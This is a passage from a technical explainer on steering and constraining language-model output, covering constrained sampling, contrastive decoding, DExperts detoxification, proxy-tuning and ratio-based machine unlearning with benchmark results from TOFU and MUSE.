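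Output that is guaranteed to obey the rule can still have the wrong distribution. In the three-digit example, globally constrained decoding would still give 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, because both first digits have an acceptable completion within the limit. Dang and colleagues' second method therefore trains a hidden Markov model to imitate the language model. The hidden Markov model is much simpler and summarises the text so far in a hidden state, so the method can add up the probabilities of all acceptable continuations exactly. It combines these lookahead probabilities with the language model's own and uses the result as the proposal for sequential Monte Carlo. The sums are exact only for the hidden Markov model, so the weights still have to correct for its differences from the language model.

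When writing database queries from questions, this proposal was correct less often than ordinary blocking with a single partial text (56.2 per cent compared with 59.8), but more often with four partial texts (67.9 compared with 65.4) and with eight (69.1 compared with 67.2). In the speed tests, globally constrained decoding took 1.10 times as long as unconstrained generation, while the version with the hidden Markov model took 3.1 to 10.2 times as long, depending on the size of that model.

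### Rejecting whole texts or single steps

Drawing whole texts until one passes the rule requires no estimate of V, but it takes many draws when acceptable texts are rare. When Kim and colleagues required 30-token texts from Gemma 2B, a two-billion-parameter model, to contain the word "amazing" but didn't mention the word in a prompt, only one text in 435 passed.

Their method, GUARD, first trains a copy of the model to approximate the conditional distribution, then draws whole texts from the copy until one passes. Every output satisfies the rule as the checking program defines it. Kim and colleagues also prove that

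KL(target‖proposal) = KL(target‖output) − ln(acceptance rate)

The proposal is the trained copy, and the output is what remains after rejection. The first term on the right measures distortion, and the second measures the computation that sampling requires. Neither term can be negative, so training the proposal towards the target limits both.

In the three-digit example, the base model as proposal has a KL divergence of 0.98 nats from the target. Its acceptance rate is 3/8, and −ln(3/8) is also 0.98, so the rejected samples account for the whole divergence and the accepted ones follow the target exactly. If the proposal is token-by-token decoding, the program accepts every sequence, so rejection corrects nothing and the whole divergence of 0.057 nats remains in the output as distortion.

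GUARD trains its proposal by repeatedly sampling from it and raising the probability of acceptable texts that it produces too rarely. A prompt asking for the required property makes acceptable texts common enough at the start for training to progress. After 800,000 training samples, the acceptance rate for "amazing" had risen from 0.0023 to 0.416, so each accepted text took about 2.4 attempts on average instead of 435. In a second test, where GPT-2 had to give a happy ending to a story with an unhappy opening, the rate rose from 0.005 to 0.306. Generation needs fewer attempts after this training, but each new rule needs its own training run.

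Prompting alone also raised the acceptance rate, but the prompted texts had "amazing" near the beginning far more often than texts from the target distribution did. They were also less varied, with an average similarity between texts of 0.49, compared with 0.37 for both GUARD and the target.

Rejection can also work one step at a time, with a score instead of a strict rule. The program draws a next step from the base model and accepts it with probability V/e^B, where e^B is the highest possible weight. If the values of V are exact, this samples the exact tilt, and it needs only samples from the base model, not its probabilities. But the average number of proposals per step can reach e^(2B), which is about 55 when B = 2 and about 485 million when B = 10.

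Madhow and colleagues replace the fixed ceiling with a learned one, called a learnable Chernoff baseline, that depends on the current state of the text. They set it using the Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for the probability of extreme values. A lower ceiling means fewer rejections, but the estimated value may exceed it with a probability of at most δ. Steps whose estimated value exceeds the ceiling appear less often than they should, because the program can't accept them with a probability greater than one.

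They prove that the total variation caused by these ceilings is at most a sum over all steps, where each term is δ times a factor that grows as the ceiling fits the values less well. The proof assumes that scores are bounded and that at most a fixed fraction of proposals exceed the ceiling at every state. The bound compares the output with a process that uses the estimated values, so the distance from the ideal tilt also includes the error in those estimates.

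The main language test used LLaDA, an eight-billion-parameter diffusion model, which fills in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The task was to write three sentences beginning with the letters A, B and C, each worth a third of a point. At β = 0.1, step-by-step rejection with a fixed ceiling scored 0.923 on average and needed 12.6 times as many model calls as unguided generation. With learned ceilings, it scored 0.917 and needed 1.59 times as many calls as unguided generation. Best-of-2 sampling, which writes two texts and keeps the better one, scored 0.893.

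This test used δ = 0.5. At that value the proved bound is at least 1, the largest possible total variation distance, so the theorem doesn't explain the close match. The theory also covers models that generate text from left to right, but the experiments used only diffusion models.

### When exact sampling gives worse text

Sampling more exactly does not always improve the text. Gareev and colleagues compared token-by-token and whole-text versions of top-k and top-π on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The whole-text version keeps the base model's relative probabilities for all texts that never use a dropped token. They approximated this version by drawing 500 texts from the token-by-token version for each final sample and applying a standard accept-or-reject procedure.

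MAUVE measures similarity to human writing on a scale from 0 to 1. For the largest model with k = 100, the token-by-token version scored 0.377 and the whole-text version scored 0.061. With π = 0.9, the scores were 0.507 and 0.110. Samples from the whole-text versions were also more repetitive and often contained stray symbols, code fragments and disconnected phrases.

Gareev and colleagues give three likely reasons. Whole-text sampling favours shorter texts, because every extra token lowers a text's probability. A model's most probable texts are often poor. Language models also give repetitive loops too much probability, which token-by-token rescaling happens to reduce.

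The last effect can be large. Suppose a rule keeps tokens with a total probability of 0.9 at each step of ordinary prose. Token-by-token rescaling divides by 0.9 each time, which makes the prose about 38,000 times more probable over 100 tokens. In a loop, the next token is almost certain and the rule drops almost nothing, so rescaling barely changes the loop's probability. Whole-text sampling multiplies the probabilities of the prose and the loop by the same constant, so the prose loses this advantage.

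The result counts more against the choice of target distribution than against sampling from it accurately. Developers drop unlikely tokens to make text read better, and they have no other reason to want the base model's distribution over texts that avoid those tokens. Function calls are different because the rule describes what a valid answer must look like. In Dang and colleagues' tests, using more partial texts brought the output closer to exact conditional sampling and generally made the answers more accurate.

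Gareev and colleagues did not test ratios between models, but ratios could favor loops in a similar way. If a repeated phrase runs for 100 tokens and each token has a ratio of 1.1, whole-text reweighting multiplies its weight by nearly 14,000. Token-by-token rescaling cancels nearly all of that gain if the base model is almost certain of each token. Developers usually choose α by judging token-by-token output, so the same α may be too strong for exact whole-text sampling.

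Their experiments used small models, English text and automatic measures, and they note that whole-text sampling may improve as models become better calibrated. The whole-text tilt is guaranteed to reach its average score with the least possible divergence from the base model. A token-by-token method lacks this guarantee, even if it writes better text.

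## How well does steering with small tuned models work?

Applying a ratio one token at a time doesn't guarantee anything about whole texts, so the evidence for it comes from experiments. The best-known experiments date from 2021 to 2024 and used models that newer models have far surpassed. Their numbers are out of date, but later methods still build on their formulas.

### Toxicity and sentiment

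Liu and colleagues made the expert and anti-expert for DExperts by fine-tuning copies of GPT-2 on public comments that people had labelled for toxicity. They trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators called toxic, and the expert on about 1.4 million that no annotator called toxic. They used GPT-2 Large as the base model and set the strength α to 2.

Each method generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 harmless prompts, and the Perspective API classifier scored them for toxicity. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations was rated toxic. It also gives perplexity, which measures how poorly a larger GPT-2 model predicts the text. Low perplexity usually means the text is fluent.

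| Method | At least one toxic text in 25 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unchanged | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| Expert alone | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| Further training on the least toxic web pages | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| Base model with anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| Base model with pair made from GPT-2 Small | 11.8% | 38.2 |
| Base model with pair made from GPT-2 Large | 12.8% | 32.4 |

If every text had the same independent chance of being toxic, the drop from 52.0 to 12.8 per cent would mean that the share of toxic texts fell from about 2.9 to 0.5 per cent. The expert alone did little better than GPT-2, even though it was tuned only on comments that nobody had flagged. The useful signal comes from the difference between two models tuned on the same kind of text.

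Human raters saw a smaller effect. On 120 prompts, they judged the steered text less toxic 10 per cent more often than they judged GPT-2's text less toxic, and they rated the two equally fluent. The effect was probably smaller partly because most continuations of a harmless prompt are harmless, so raters often had little difference to judge.

The method needs little data or training time. Three minutes of training on about 650 toxic comments, using one GPU, reduced toxicity to roughly the level of the strongest earlier method, which produced a toxic text for 21.7 per cent of prompts.

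Liu and colleagues also steered sentiment, using a pair of models trained on about 4,000 positive and 4,000 negative film reviews. On neutral prompts, the share of positive continuations rose from 50 to 94 per cent. On prompts that GPT-2 had always continued negatively, it rose from 0 to 36 per cent with both models and to 4 per cent with only the anti-expert. Using only the positive expert raised it to 44 per cent, but tended to turn every text into a film review. Steering towards negative sentiment was easier. On prompts that GPT-2 nearly always continued positively, the positive share fell from 99 to 36 per cent.

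### Why tiny probabilities need a mask

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, dropped the fine-tuning altogether. They compare a large model with a small one from the same family, neither of them tuned. The large model serves as both base model and expert, and the small one as the anti-expert. Each candidate token gets the score

ln(large model's probability) − ln(small model's probability)

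A search procedure looks for the continuation with the highest total score. The idea is that small models repeat themselves and go off topic more than large ones do, so a token that is much more probable under the large model than under the small one is probably a good choice.

On its own, this score fails badly. In one of their examples, a good next token is "1961", which the large model gives a probability of 0.1. "NetMessage" makes no sense there, and its probability is about 3 in a billion under the large model and 8 in 100 trillion under the small one. The first number is about 37,500 times the second, which gives "NetMessage" the highest score of all. Training does little to make such tiny probabilities accurate, so their ratio is mostly noise.

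The score can also penalise a correct token. After "unic", both models give the ending "orn" a probability close to 0.99, so the log ratio is only 0.0006, lower than that of many wrong endings.

Li and colleagues fix both problems with a plausibility mask, which keeps only tokens whose probability under the large model is at least one tenth of the most likely token's. "NetMessage" falls far below this threshold. After "unic", the threshold is about 0.099 and all the tokens other than "orn" have a combined probability of about 0.01, so only "orn" remains and the ratio has no effect. When the large model gives several tokens similar probabilities, they can all pass the mask, and the ratio determines the choice among them.

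Removing the mask from contrastive decoding on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL lowered its score on MAUVE, which measures similarity to human writing, from 0.92 to 0.01. Perplexity rose from 18 to about 200,000.

The general formula is less fragile because it multiplies the ratio by the base model's own probability. At α = 1, the weight of "NetMessage" would be 3 in a billion times 37,500, or about 0.0001. At α = 2, the ratio is squared and the weight becomes 4.2, more than any sensible token is likely to have. A mask therefore matters more as α grows, and DExperts, which ran at α = 2 and above, needed its own rule for removing unlikely tokens.

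With the mask in place, human raters judged text from contrastive decoding more coherent than text from nucleus (top-p) sampling 2.6 times as often as the reverse, averaged over news, Wikipedia and story prompts. Nucleus sampling draws only from the most probable tokens that together make up 95 per cent of the probability. For fluency the ratio was 1.4, and on stories by GPT-2 XL the raters preferred nucleus sampling. In summarisation, using a small summarising model as the anti-expert gave worse summaries than using none, probably because the small model's most likely summaries were already good.

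In *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, O'Brien and Lewis (2023) tested the method on problems with right answers. They put the base probability back into the formula and used Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA as the large model and a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the small one. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, the large model alone solved 51.0 per cent. With contrast, it solved 57.7 per cent at α = 0.25, 56.8 at 0.5 and 44.6 at 1. Replacing the small model with a 7-billion-parameter one gave worse results than using no contrast.

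The gain did not extend to every test. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 72.2 to 69.9 per cent, and accuracy on a harder set of mathematics problems did not improve. O'Brien and Lewis also read 100 answers from each version. Arithmetic slips rose from 4 to 8, while missing steps fell from 22 to 20 and misunderstandings from 24 to 21. These differences are too small to be conclusive, but a separate test of bare arithmetic also showed no benefit.

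### Subtracting faults or imitating a larger model

Li and colleagues explain contrastive decoding as removing a weak model's faults, and they have direct evidence for it. On Wikipedia text, the large model's average log probability per token was −0.79 for repetitive text and −3.20 for human writing, so a search for the most probable text would choose the repetition. The log ratio of the large model's probability to the small model's reversed the order, with 0.21 for the repetitive text and 0.62 for the human writing. The small model evidently favored repetition even more than the large one did.

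This works only if the two models make the same mistakes. Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *EpiCoDe*, compare each model's logits with those of an imaginary perfect model. The error after contrast is then

(1 + α) × strong model's error − α × weak model's error

Suppose α is 0.5, the strong model's typical error is 1 and the weak model's is 2. If the errors are perfectly correlated, contrast reduces the typical error to 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, half the strong model's own. If they are independent, the typical error is √(1.5² + 1²), or about 1.8, which is worse than using the strong model alone. With these numbers, contrast helps only if the correlation between the errors is above 0.75. Contrast can also overshoot when the errors are perfectly correlated. If α is 1 and the weak model's error is 4, the result is 2 − 4 = −2, an error twice as large as the strong model's and in the opposite direction.

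In Tao and colleagues' own tests, the gains were small. For a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, contrast raised accuracy by 0.5 points on legal questions and 1.2 on logic puzzles, but lowered it by 0.4 on mathematics. Their full method, which first moves the model's weights further in the direction training moved them, raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points on the three tasks.

Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, offer a different explanation, in which the subtraction predicts the output of a larger model that nobody has trained. Suppose a token's logit is 2 in a small model and 3 in a large one. If the trend continues, it will be higher still in a larger model. Chang and colleagues prove that when every token's logit follows a straight line against the logarithm of model size, contrastive decoding gives exactly the logits of a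 hypothetical model, up to a constant scale. With the base probability included, the size of that model is

large model's size × (large model's size / small model's size)^α

For O'Brien and Lewis's pair, this comes to about 167 billion parameters at α = 0.25, 430 billion at 0.5 and 2.8 trillion at 1. A real 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the same family would presumably solve more word problems than the 65-billion-parameter one, but accuracy fell from 51.0 to 44.6 per cent at α = 1. The straight line seems to hold only for small α, if at all.

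Part of the evidence for extrapolation is that it fits the observed patterns. It explains why a large gap in size works best, since two distant points fix a line better than two close ones. It also explains why the models should come from the same family. If the small model had been trained on different news and mentioned one politician far more often, the subtraction would exaggerate the large model's preference for the rival. But researchers already knew of both patterns, and the idea of shared faults explains the benefit of using the same family equally well.

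Reweighting can favor a worse answer on easy questions, a failure Chang and colleagues call "obvious blindness". In their example, the clues in a question point to "bees". Both models give that answer a high probability, but only the large one gives much to "invertebrates". Suppose both models give "bees" 0.6, while "invertebrates" has 0.1 in the large model and 0.005 in the small one. At α = 1 the weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for "bees" and 0.1 × 20 = 2 for "invertebrates", so the worse answer gets the higher weight. The plausibility mask doesn't prevent this, since 0.1 is above the threshold of 0.06.

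One remedy fits a curve to each token's probability across several model sizes and estimates where it levels off. A small model is then trained so that subtracting its logits from the large model's gives this estimate. On two sets of language tests, a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model using this method predicted the answers at least as well as the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, and far better than it did with ordinary contrastive decoding. This supports the view that extrapolating in a straight line causes the errors, but it isn't conclusive because the remedy also gives the small model extra training.

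The two explanations describe the same subtraction. If a fault shrinks steadily as models grow, removing it has the same effect as extrapolating to a larger model. The explanations differ on cases where the small model is already right, which extrapolation explains better.

### Moving fine-tuning from a small model to a large one

Developers often have a small model that they can afford to fine-tune and a large one that they can't. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, use the small model's tuned and untuned versions as the expert and anti-expert:

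new probability ∝ large untuned × (small tuned / small untuned)

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) arrived at the same formula in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* and called it emulated fine-tuning. Their example is a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model answers with a place but gets the city wrong, while the large untuned model has the right facts but doesn't reliably answer the question asked. The small pair's ratio favours places over dates, and the large model's probabilities favour the right place.

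The method relies on a transfer assumption, that fine-tuning would change the large model in the same way as it changed the small one:

ln(large tuned / large untuned) ≈ ln(small tuned / small untuned)

If the two sides were equal for every token in every context, the formula would reproduce the large tuned model exactly. In practice they differ, and experiments are needed to measure by how much.

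Liu, Han and colleagues tested this with Llama 2, which Meta released in both untuned and chat versions. The two small models had 7 billion parameters each. The table gives results for the 70-billion-parameter model, in per cent.

| Test | 70B untuned | 7B chat alone | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (win rate) | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Word problems solved | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
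| Toxic continuations (lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| Misleading questions, true and informative answers | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

On average, proxy-tuning closed 91.1 per cent of the gap between the untuned and chat models at 13 billion parameters, and 88.1 per cent at 70 billion. At the larger size, the proxy-tuned model closed only about 53 per cent of the gap on word problems, but did better than the chat model on open-ended misleading questions.

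The averages also start from a very low baseline, because an untuned model hardly follows instructions. By the same measure, the 7-billion-parameter chat model alone closes about 87 per cent of the gap at 13 billion parameters and 76 per cent at 70 billion. The small model alone therefore provides most of the improvement, and proxy-tuning adds the rest.

Mitchell and colleagues used a stricter measure, counting only gains over the small tuned model's score. They tested models from the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families on 256 everyday requests and 256 questions about science, history and similar subjects, with GPT-4 judging the answers. Combining a large untuned model with the tuned and untuned versions of a small one gave nearly 70 per cent of the gain in factual accuracy that a large tuned model would bring. The gain in helpfulness was smaller. The reverse combination, a small untuned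 model with the tuned and untuned versions of a large one, mainly improved helpfulness. Models therefore seem to get their factual knowledge mostly from the first stage of training and their helpful way of answering mostly from fine-tuning.

The choice of judge adds some uncertainty. GPT-4 and paid human annotators agreed on whether an answer contained a factual error in only 61 of 100 cases. Mitchell and colleagues checked 30 of the disagreements themselves and sided with GPT-4 in 77 per cent of them.

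Liu, Han and colleagues also used proxy-tuning to transfer narrower skills. Steered by a small model trained on trivia questions, the 70-billion-parameter model answered 62.7 per cent correctly, compared with 63.1 per cent after direct training. It solved 53.9 per cent of word problems, against 67.9 per cent after direct training. Almost all its answers ended with a special marker that only the small expert had learned to use, so the ratio can make even very unlikely tokens the most likely.

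Steering worked less well for programming. The 7-billion-parameter code model alone passed 68.9 per cent of one set of problems and 53.6 per cent of another. Using it to steer the 70-billion-parameter model gave 70.7 and 50.6 per cent, and steering the 13-billion-parameter model gave lower scores on both sets. The three models together therefore did worse than the small one alone in three of the four comparisons, and running all three takes much more computation. Liu, Han and colleagues suspect that more general pretraining adds little once a model has been specialised.

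A weak pair of small models can still help a stronger model. Steering GPT-3.5 with such a pair raised its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about recent news from 54.2 to 56.5 per cent, although the small expert scored only 37.2 per cent on its own. This was close to a best case, because the expert had been trained on articles retrieved for those questions.

### When the small models have nothing to transfer

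The transfer assumption fails completely when a behaviour appears only in the large model. Suppose the large model has memorised a paragraph and gives the next word a probability of 0.9. Neither small model has memorised it, and both give the word 0.01, so the ratio of their probabilities is 1. If the ratios for the other words are also near 1, the large model's probabilities hardly change, and it keeps reciting the paragraph. A higher α doesn't help, because 1 raised to any power is still 1.

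Steering depends on the small tuned and untuned models differing in a given context, even if neither can do the task itself. For example, a small chat model may have learned to decline a kind of request that neither small model could carry out. The first word of its reply will then differ from the untuned model's, and the ratio of their probabilities will push the large model to decline too. A memorised paragraph doesn't produce this difference, because neither small model can distinguish its start from that of any other text.

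Less severe failures are harder to notice. On word problems, the proxy-tuned version of Llama 2 70B scores 20 points below the chat version, which suggests that tuning taught the larger model something that the small pair's ratio doesn't contain. A developer can check for this problem by collecting examples of the unwanted behaviour from the large model and computing the small pair's log ratio on them. If the ratio is close to zero, steering with that pair will do little to change that behaviour.

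### What stronger steering costs

Stronger steering usually makes text less fluent. In Liu and colleagues' sentiment tests, perplexity rose from 29 to about 46 at strength α = 3.2. They chose this value because above it, each further gain in sentiment reduced fluency more than before.

Stronger steering can also make a model less useful. Liu, Han and colleagues varied the steering strength α from 0.2 to 2 when proxy-tuning Llama 2 on misleading questions. The share of true answers rose throughout, but the share of informative answers peaked at α = 0.4, perhaps because stronger steering makes the model decline to answer more often. Refusals are rarely false, so a test of truthfulness alone would not have shown the drop in informative answers.

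Mitchell and colleagues show how a developer can adjust the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness without retraining. They tuned one 7-billion-parameter model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then mixed the two log ratios in varying proportions. As the mix changed, the answers moved smoothly from more helpful to less harmful. Applying the same ratios to a 70-billion-parameter base model allowed more helpful answers at the same level of harm.

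They also tried ignoring the large model's influence on tokens to which the small tuned model assigned low probability. The mildest filter reduced factual errors per answer slightly, from 0.300 to 0.289, but stricter filters raised them to about 0.35. Extreme ratios evidently do little damage at a strength of 1.

Running three models is slow, but the small tuned model produces the same token as the three combined most of the time. Mitchell and colleagues therefore used it to draft tokens for speculative sampling, which made generation up to about 2.5 times faster.

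Detoxification may also suppress harmless language by or about minorities. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that automatic classifiers overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minority groups and in text by members of racial minorities. If the labels used to train an expert and anti-expert have the same bias, the expert will be trained on less of this language and the anti-expert on more, so reweighting by their ratio will make it rarer even when it is harmless. A biased classifier would then score this loss as a reduction in toxicity. Liu and colleagues added human raters partly for this reason, but their tests measured toxicity, fluency, diversity and relevance, so they don't show how the method affects minority dialects.

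### Steering the training data instead

In a recent successor, *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a small toxic model to clean training text. They argue that steering during generation can't fully suppress what a model has already learned from toxic data. They prompt a model to rewrite hateful passages while keeping the rest of their meaning, and steer the rewriting with a half-billion-parameter anti-expert that they trained on the same passages.

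This version of contrast is more selective than the original. At each step, it measures how far the two models' probabilities differ, then lowers the logits of only the tokens the toxic model favours most strongly. The measured difference determines how many tokens to penalise and by how much, which avoids tuning a fixed α by hand. However, the penalty uses the size of the toxic model's logits instead of a log ratio, so the result is no longer an exponential tilt and is not guaranteed to be the smallest change that achieves the desired effect.

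The program writes several versions of each passage and keeps the one with the best combined score for low toxicity and similarity to the original. Shao and colleagues then fine-tuned older models on the cleaned text. For GPT-2 XL, the chance that at least one of 25 texts was toxic fell from 42 to 18 per cent.

The experiment used the same classifier, Detoxify, to help choose the rewritten passages and to measure the final toxicity, so some of the improvement may be specific to Detoxify's scoring. The models had also already completed their original training on uncleaned web text, so the experiment shows only the effect of further training on cleaned text. After that training, however, the model can generate text without running a second model at every token.

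## Can reweighting imitate a model that never saw certain data?

A developer may want to undo the influence of particular training data, such as a private person's details, a copyrighted book or news from after a certain date. This task is called machine unlearning. The data to be forgotten is the forget set, and the remaining data is the retain set. The ideal result is the retrained model, which the developer would get by repeating the training without the forget set. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) defines unlearning as finding the output distribution closest to the retrained model's.

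A model retrained without certain data still answers questions about that data, usually by guessing, and some of its guesses are right. A model that refuses all such questions, or answers them correctly less often than guessing would, is therefore a poor imitation.

The ratio formula reaches this target exactly in one ideal case. If the base model, which was trained on all the data, is also the anti-expert, the formula at α = 1 returns the expert, so using the retrained model as the expert gives the retrained model. This has no practical use, because a developer who has the retrained model doesn't need to imitate it. But the formula depends on the expert and anti-expert only through their ratio. If two small models, one trained without the forget set and one with it, had the same ratio as the two large ones, the developer would only have to retrain a small model. This is the transfer assumption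 behind proxy-tuning, applied to the effect of missing data.

### How TOFU and MUSE measure forgetting

To test an imitation, researchers must compare it with a model retrained without the data. The two main benchmarks make this practical by adding the data in a short fine-tuning stage, so researchers need to repeat only that stage. Their results may not carry over to data that a model saw during pretraining, which is much longer.

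For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. The authors don't exist, so a model can only have learned about them from this data. After fine-tuning on all 200, the model has to forget 2, 10 or 20 of them.

The main measure starts from a truth ratio for each question:

truth ratio = average probability of five wrong answers / probability of a paraphrased correct answer

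Maini and colleagues divide the average probability a model gives to wrong answers by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the correct answer, adjusting each probability for the answer's length. They use a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording. If a model gives the correct paraphrase 0.8 and the wrong answers 0.4 on average, the ratio is 0.5. The ratio should usually be closer to 1 for a model that was not trained on information about the author in the question. It can therefore detect when a model has learned to decline a question but still gives the true answer a higher probability than the false ones.

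A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models on the forget set, using the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. The test's p-value is the forget quality, and a value above 0.05 counts as a pass. Comparing whole distributions makes sense because two models retrained with different random seeds will disagree on individual questions. But a pass only means that the test found no difference, and the same difference is harder to detect when the forget set has 40 questions (the smallest) than when it has 400 (the largest).

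A separate utility score is the harmonic mean of nine measurements on the other invented authors, real authors and general facts, so one very low measurement pulls the score down. None of the four methods Maini and colleagues tested passed on the smallest forget set. On larger sets, the models that reached high forget quality had become unusable, and one output "running running running" in response to a question about an author's plans.

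*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text, either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books, and lists six requirements for making a model forget it. The owner of the data wants no verbatim copying, no remaining knowledge of the content and no sign that the model trained on it. The company running the model wants it to stay useful, forget large amounts of text and handle repeated removal requests.

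The copying score measures how much the model's continuation of a passage overlaps with the real one, and the knowledge score measures how well it answers questions about the text. On the news articles, the original model scored 58.4 for copying and 63.9 for knowledge, while the retrained model scored 20.8 and 33.1. The retrained model still scored above zero because continuations share common words and some answers are easy to guess. Gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the forget set, scored zero on both. It also scored zero on questions about the retain set, because it had destroyed the model.

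The privacy measure relies on a membership test, which uses a model's probabilities to guess whether a text was in its training data. Lee and colleagues compute how well the test separates the forget set from unseen articles, and report the percentage difference from the same figure for the retrained model. A large negative value means the model still assigns the forget set high probabilities, as it would for training data. If the value is large and positive, the model assigns the forget set lower probabilities than unseen text, which also reveals that the set was in the training data. They count values between −5 and 5 as a success.

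### Early attempts with a second model

Eldan and Russinovich's "Who's Harry Potter" method (2023) trains a copy of the model further on the forget set, producing what they call a reinforced model. In the version that Lee and colleagues tested, the new probability of each token is

base − α × (reinforced − base)

If the base model gives a token 0.6 and the reinforced model gives it 0.9, the result at α = 1 is 0.3. At α = 3 it is −0.3, which the program has to correct because a probability can't be negative. A ratio of probabilities avoids this problem.

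The method also has no model of what the text should look like without the forget set. On the news articles, it reduced the copying score to 19.7, close to the retrained model's score, but its score on retain-set questions fell from 55.2 to 28.3. On the Harry Potter books, it cut the copying score from 99.8 to 18.0, close to the retrained model's 14.3, and kept most of the knowledge it was meant to retain. But the reweighted model could still answer questions about the books almost as well as before, scoring 55.7 compared with 59.4 originally and 28.9 for the retrained model.

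Two later methods use different auxiliary models. Ji and colleagues (2024) trained an assistant model to remember the forget set and forget the rest, then subtracted its logits from the large model's. Offset unlearning, by Huang and colleagues (2025), adds the difference between two small models' logits to the large model's and tunes one of the small models until the combination forgets.

### UCD: one small model for each set

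Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson (2025), in *UCD*, use ordinary fine-tuning and combine the models with the formula. They start from a small model trained on neither set. They fine-tune one copy on the forget set to make the anti-expert and another on the retain set to make the expert. In most tests the base model was Llama 2 13B and the auxiliary models were versions of Llama 2 7B.

In an example from TOFU, the models were asked for the name of an author born in Baku. The original model answered "Elvin Mammadov". The retrained model, which was trained without data about him, made up the name "Leyla Qasimova", and the steered model gave the same made-up name. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) trains the model to give the forget set a low probability without moving too far from where it started. The NPO model also made up a name, but a different one.

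UCD passed the forget-quality test when the model had to forget 5 per cent of the TOFU authors. The table shows the results on MUSE's news articles for three strengths. The best imitation is the row with scores closest to the retrained model's, which isn't always the row with the lowest scores.

| Model | Copying | Privacy leakage | Forget-set questions | Retain-set questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
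| Retrained | 21.0 | 0 | 38.1 | 46.2 |
| UCD, α = 0.1 | 53.3 | −100.0 | 44.4 | 43.1 |
| UCD, α = 0.5 | 26.9 | −99.9 | 41.0 | 45.7 |
| UCD, α = 1 | 20.5 | 9.6 | 36.4 | 43.9 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 1.0 | 64.6 | 28.8 | 34.3 |

At α = 0.5, most of the copying is gone, but the membership test still identifies the forget set almost perfectly, so a developer who measured only copying would have stopped too early. At α = 1, the model is close to the retrained one on every measure, though slightly outside the range for privacy leakage.

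*GROM* (2026), which edits selected layers of the model without repeated rounds of training, later scored −3.8 for leakage on the news articles. The difference from UCD's score may not mean much, because UCD's score had a spread of 6.7 points over three runs. *EvoMU* (2026) also warns that the underlying membership test can vary a great deal between random samples of the data.

UCD needs small models that have never seen the forget set. Suriyakumar and colleagues could not run the Harry Potter test because they had no such version of Llama 2, and making one would have required training from scratch. As a substitute for the expert, they tried a model already trained with NPO. They report that this improved on NPO alone, but on the news articles the score for retain-set questions fell from 34.3 to 28.1. A variant that only lowers logits worked better with the substitute and raised that score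 to 39.3.

The method needs less hardware for training but more for use. For Llama 2 70B, training the auxiliary models took two L40S-class GPUs, while NPO ran out of memory on eight much larger H200s. Running the steered model took four H200s, compared with one for a model that had unlearned through training.

### When one value of α is enough

Suriyakumar and colleagues prove that the small models don't have to match the large ones exactly. Suppose that, for every token in every context,

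ln(small with data / small without) = m × ln(large with data / large without)

Setting α = 1/m then recovers the retrained model, because multiplying the small log ratio by 1/m gives the large log ratio. Subtracting that from the base model's log probability gives the retrained model's log probability.

Suppose a question about a forgotten author has one right and one wrong answer. The base model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, and the retrained model would give it 0.1. The small model trained on the author gives it 0.5, and the small model without that training gives it 0.1. The odds of the right answer fall from 9 to 1/9 for the large pair, a factor of 81, and from 1 to 1/9 for the small pair, a factor of 9. Ignoring the constant from renormalising, m is one half because 9 is the square root of 81.

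At α = 1, the steered model's odds of giving the right answer are 9 × 1/9 = 1, so it is still right half the time. At α = 2, the odds are 9 × 1/81 = 1/9, a probability of 0.1, which exactly matches the retrained model. At α = 3, the probability falls to about 0.01, well below the retrained model's.

With only two answers, some value of *m* nearly always fits, but *m* has to be the same everywhere. Suppose the small model learned a simpler fact as well as the large one did, so that the probability of the right answer goes from 0.9 to 0.1 in both pairs. For this fact *m* is 1, and the α = 2 that suited the first fact lowers the probability to about 0.001 instead of 0.1. Small models probably learn some facts much better than others.

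Suriyakumar and colleagues allow for this by letting *m* vary between two limits and choosing an α in the corresponding range, which makes the result approximate. In the example, α could be anything from 1 to 2, but no single value is right for both facts. They present the proposition as an initial intuition about why the method works and acknowledge that it has no rigorous guarantee in realistic settings.

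Suriyakumar and colleagues also depart from the proposition in how they train the auxiliaries. A large model trained with the data has seen both the retain set and the forget set, but their anti-expert has seen only the forget set. The ratio therefore also contains what the expert learned from the retain set, and steering may exaggerate it. This could be why Llama 2 70B, steered with 13-billion-parameter auxiliaries, had a utility of about 62 per cent on TOFU. Higher utility is welcome, but a perfect imitation would have matched the retrained model's 45 per cent. Suriyakumar and colleagues instead attribute the gain to contrastive decoding's known benefits for text quality.

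### What a small error at each token allows

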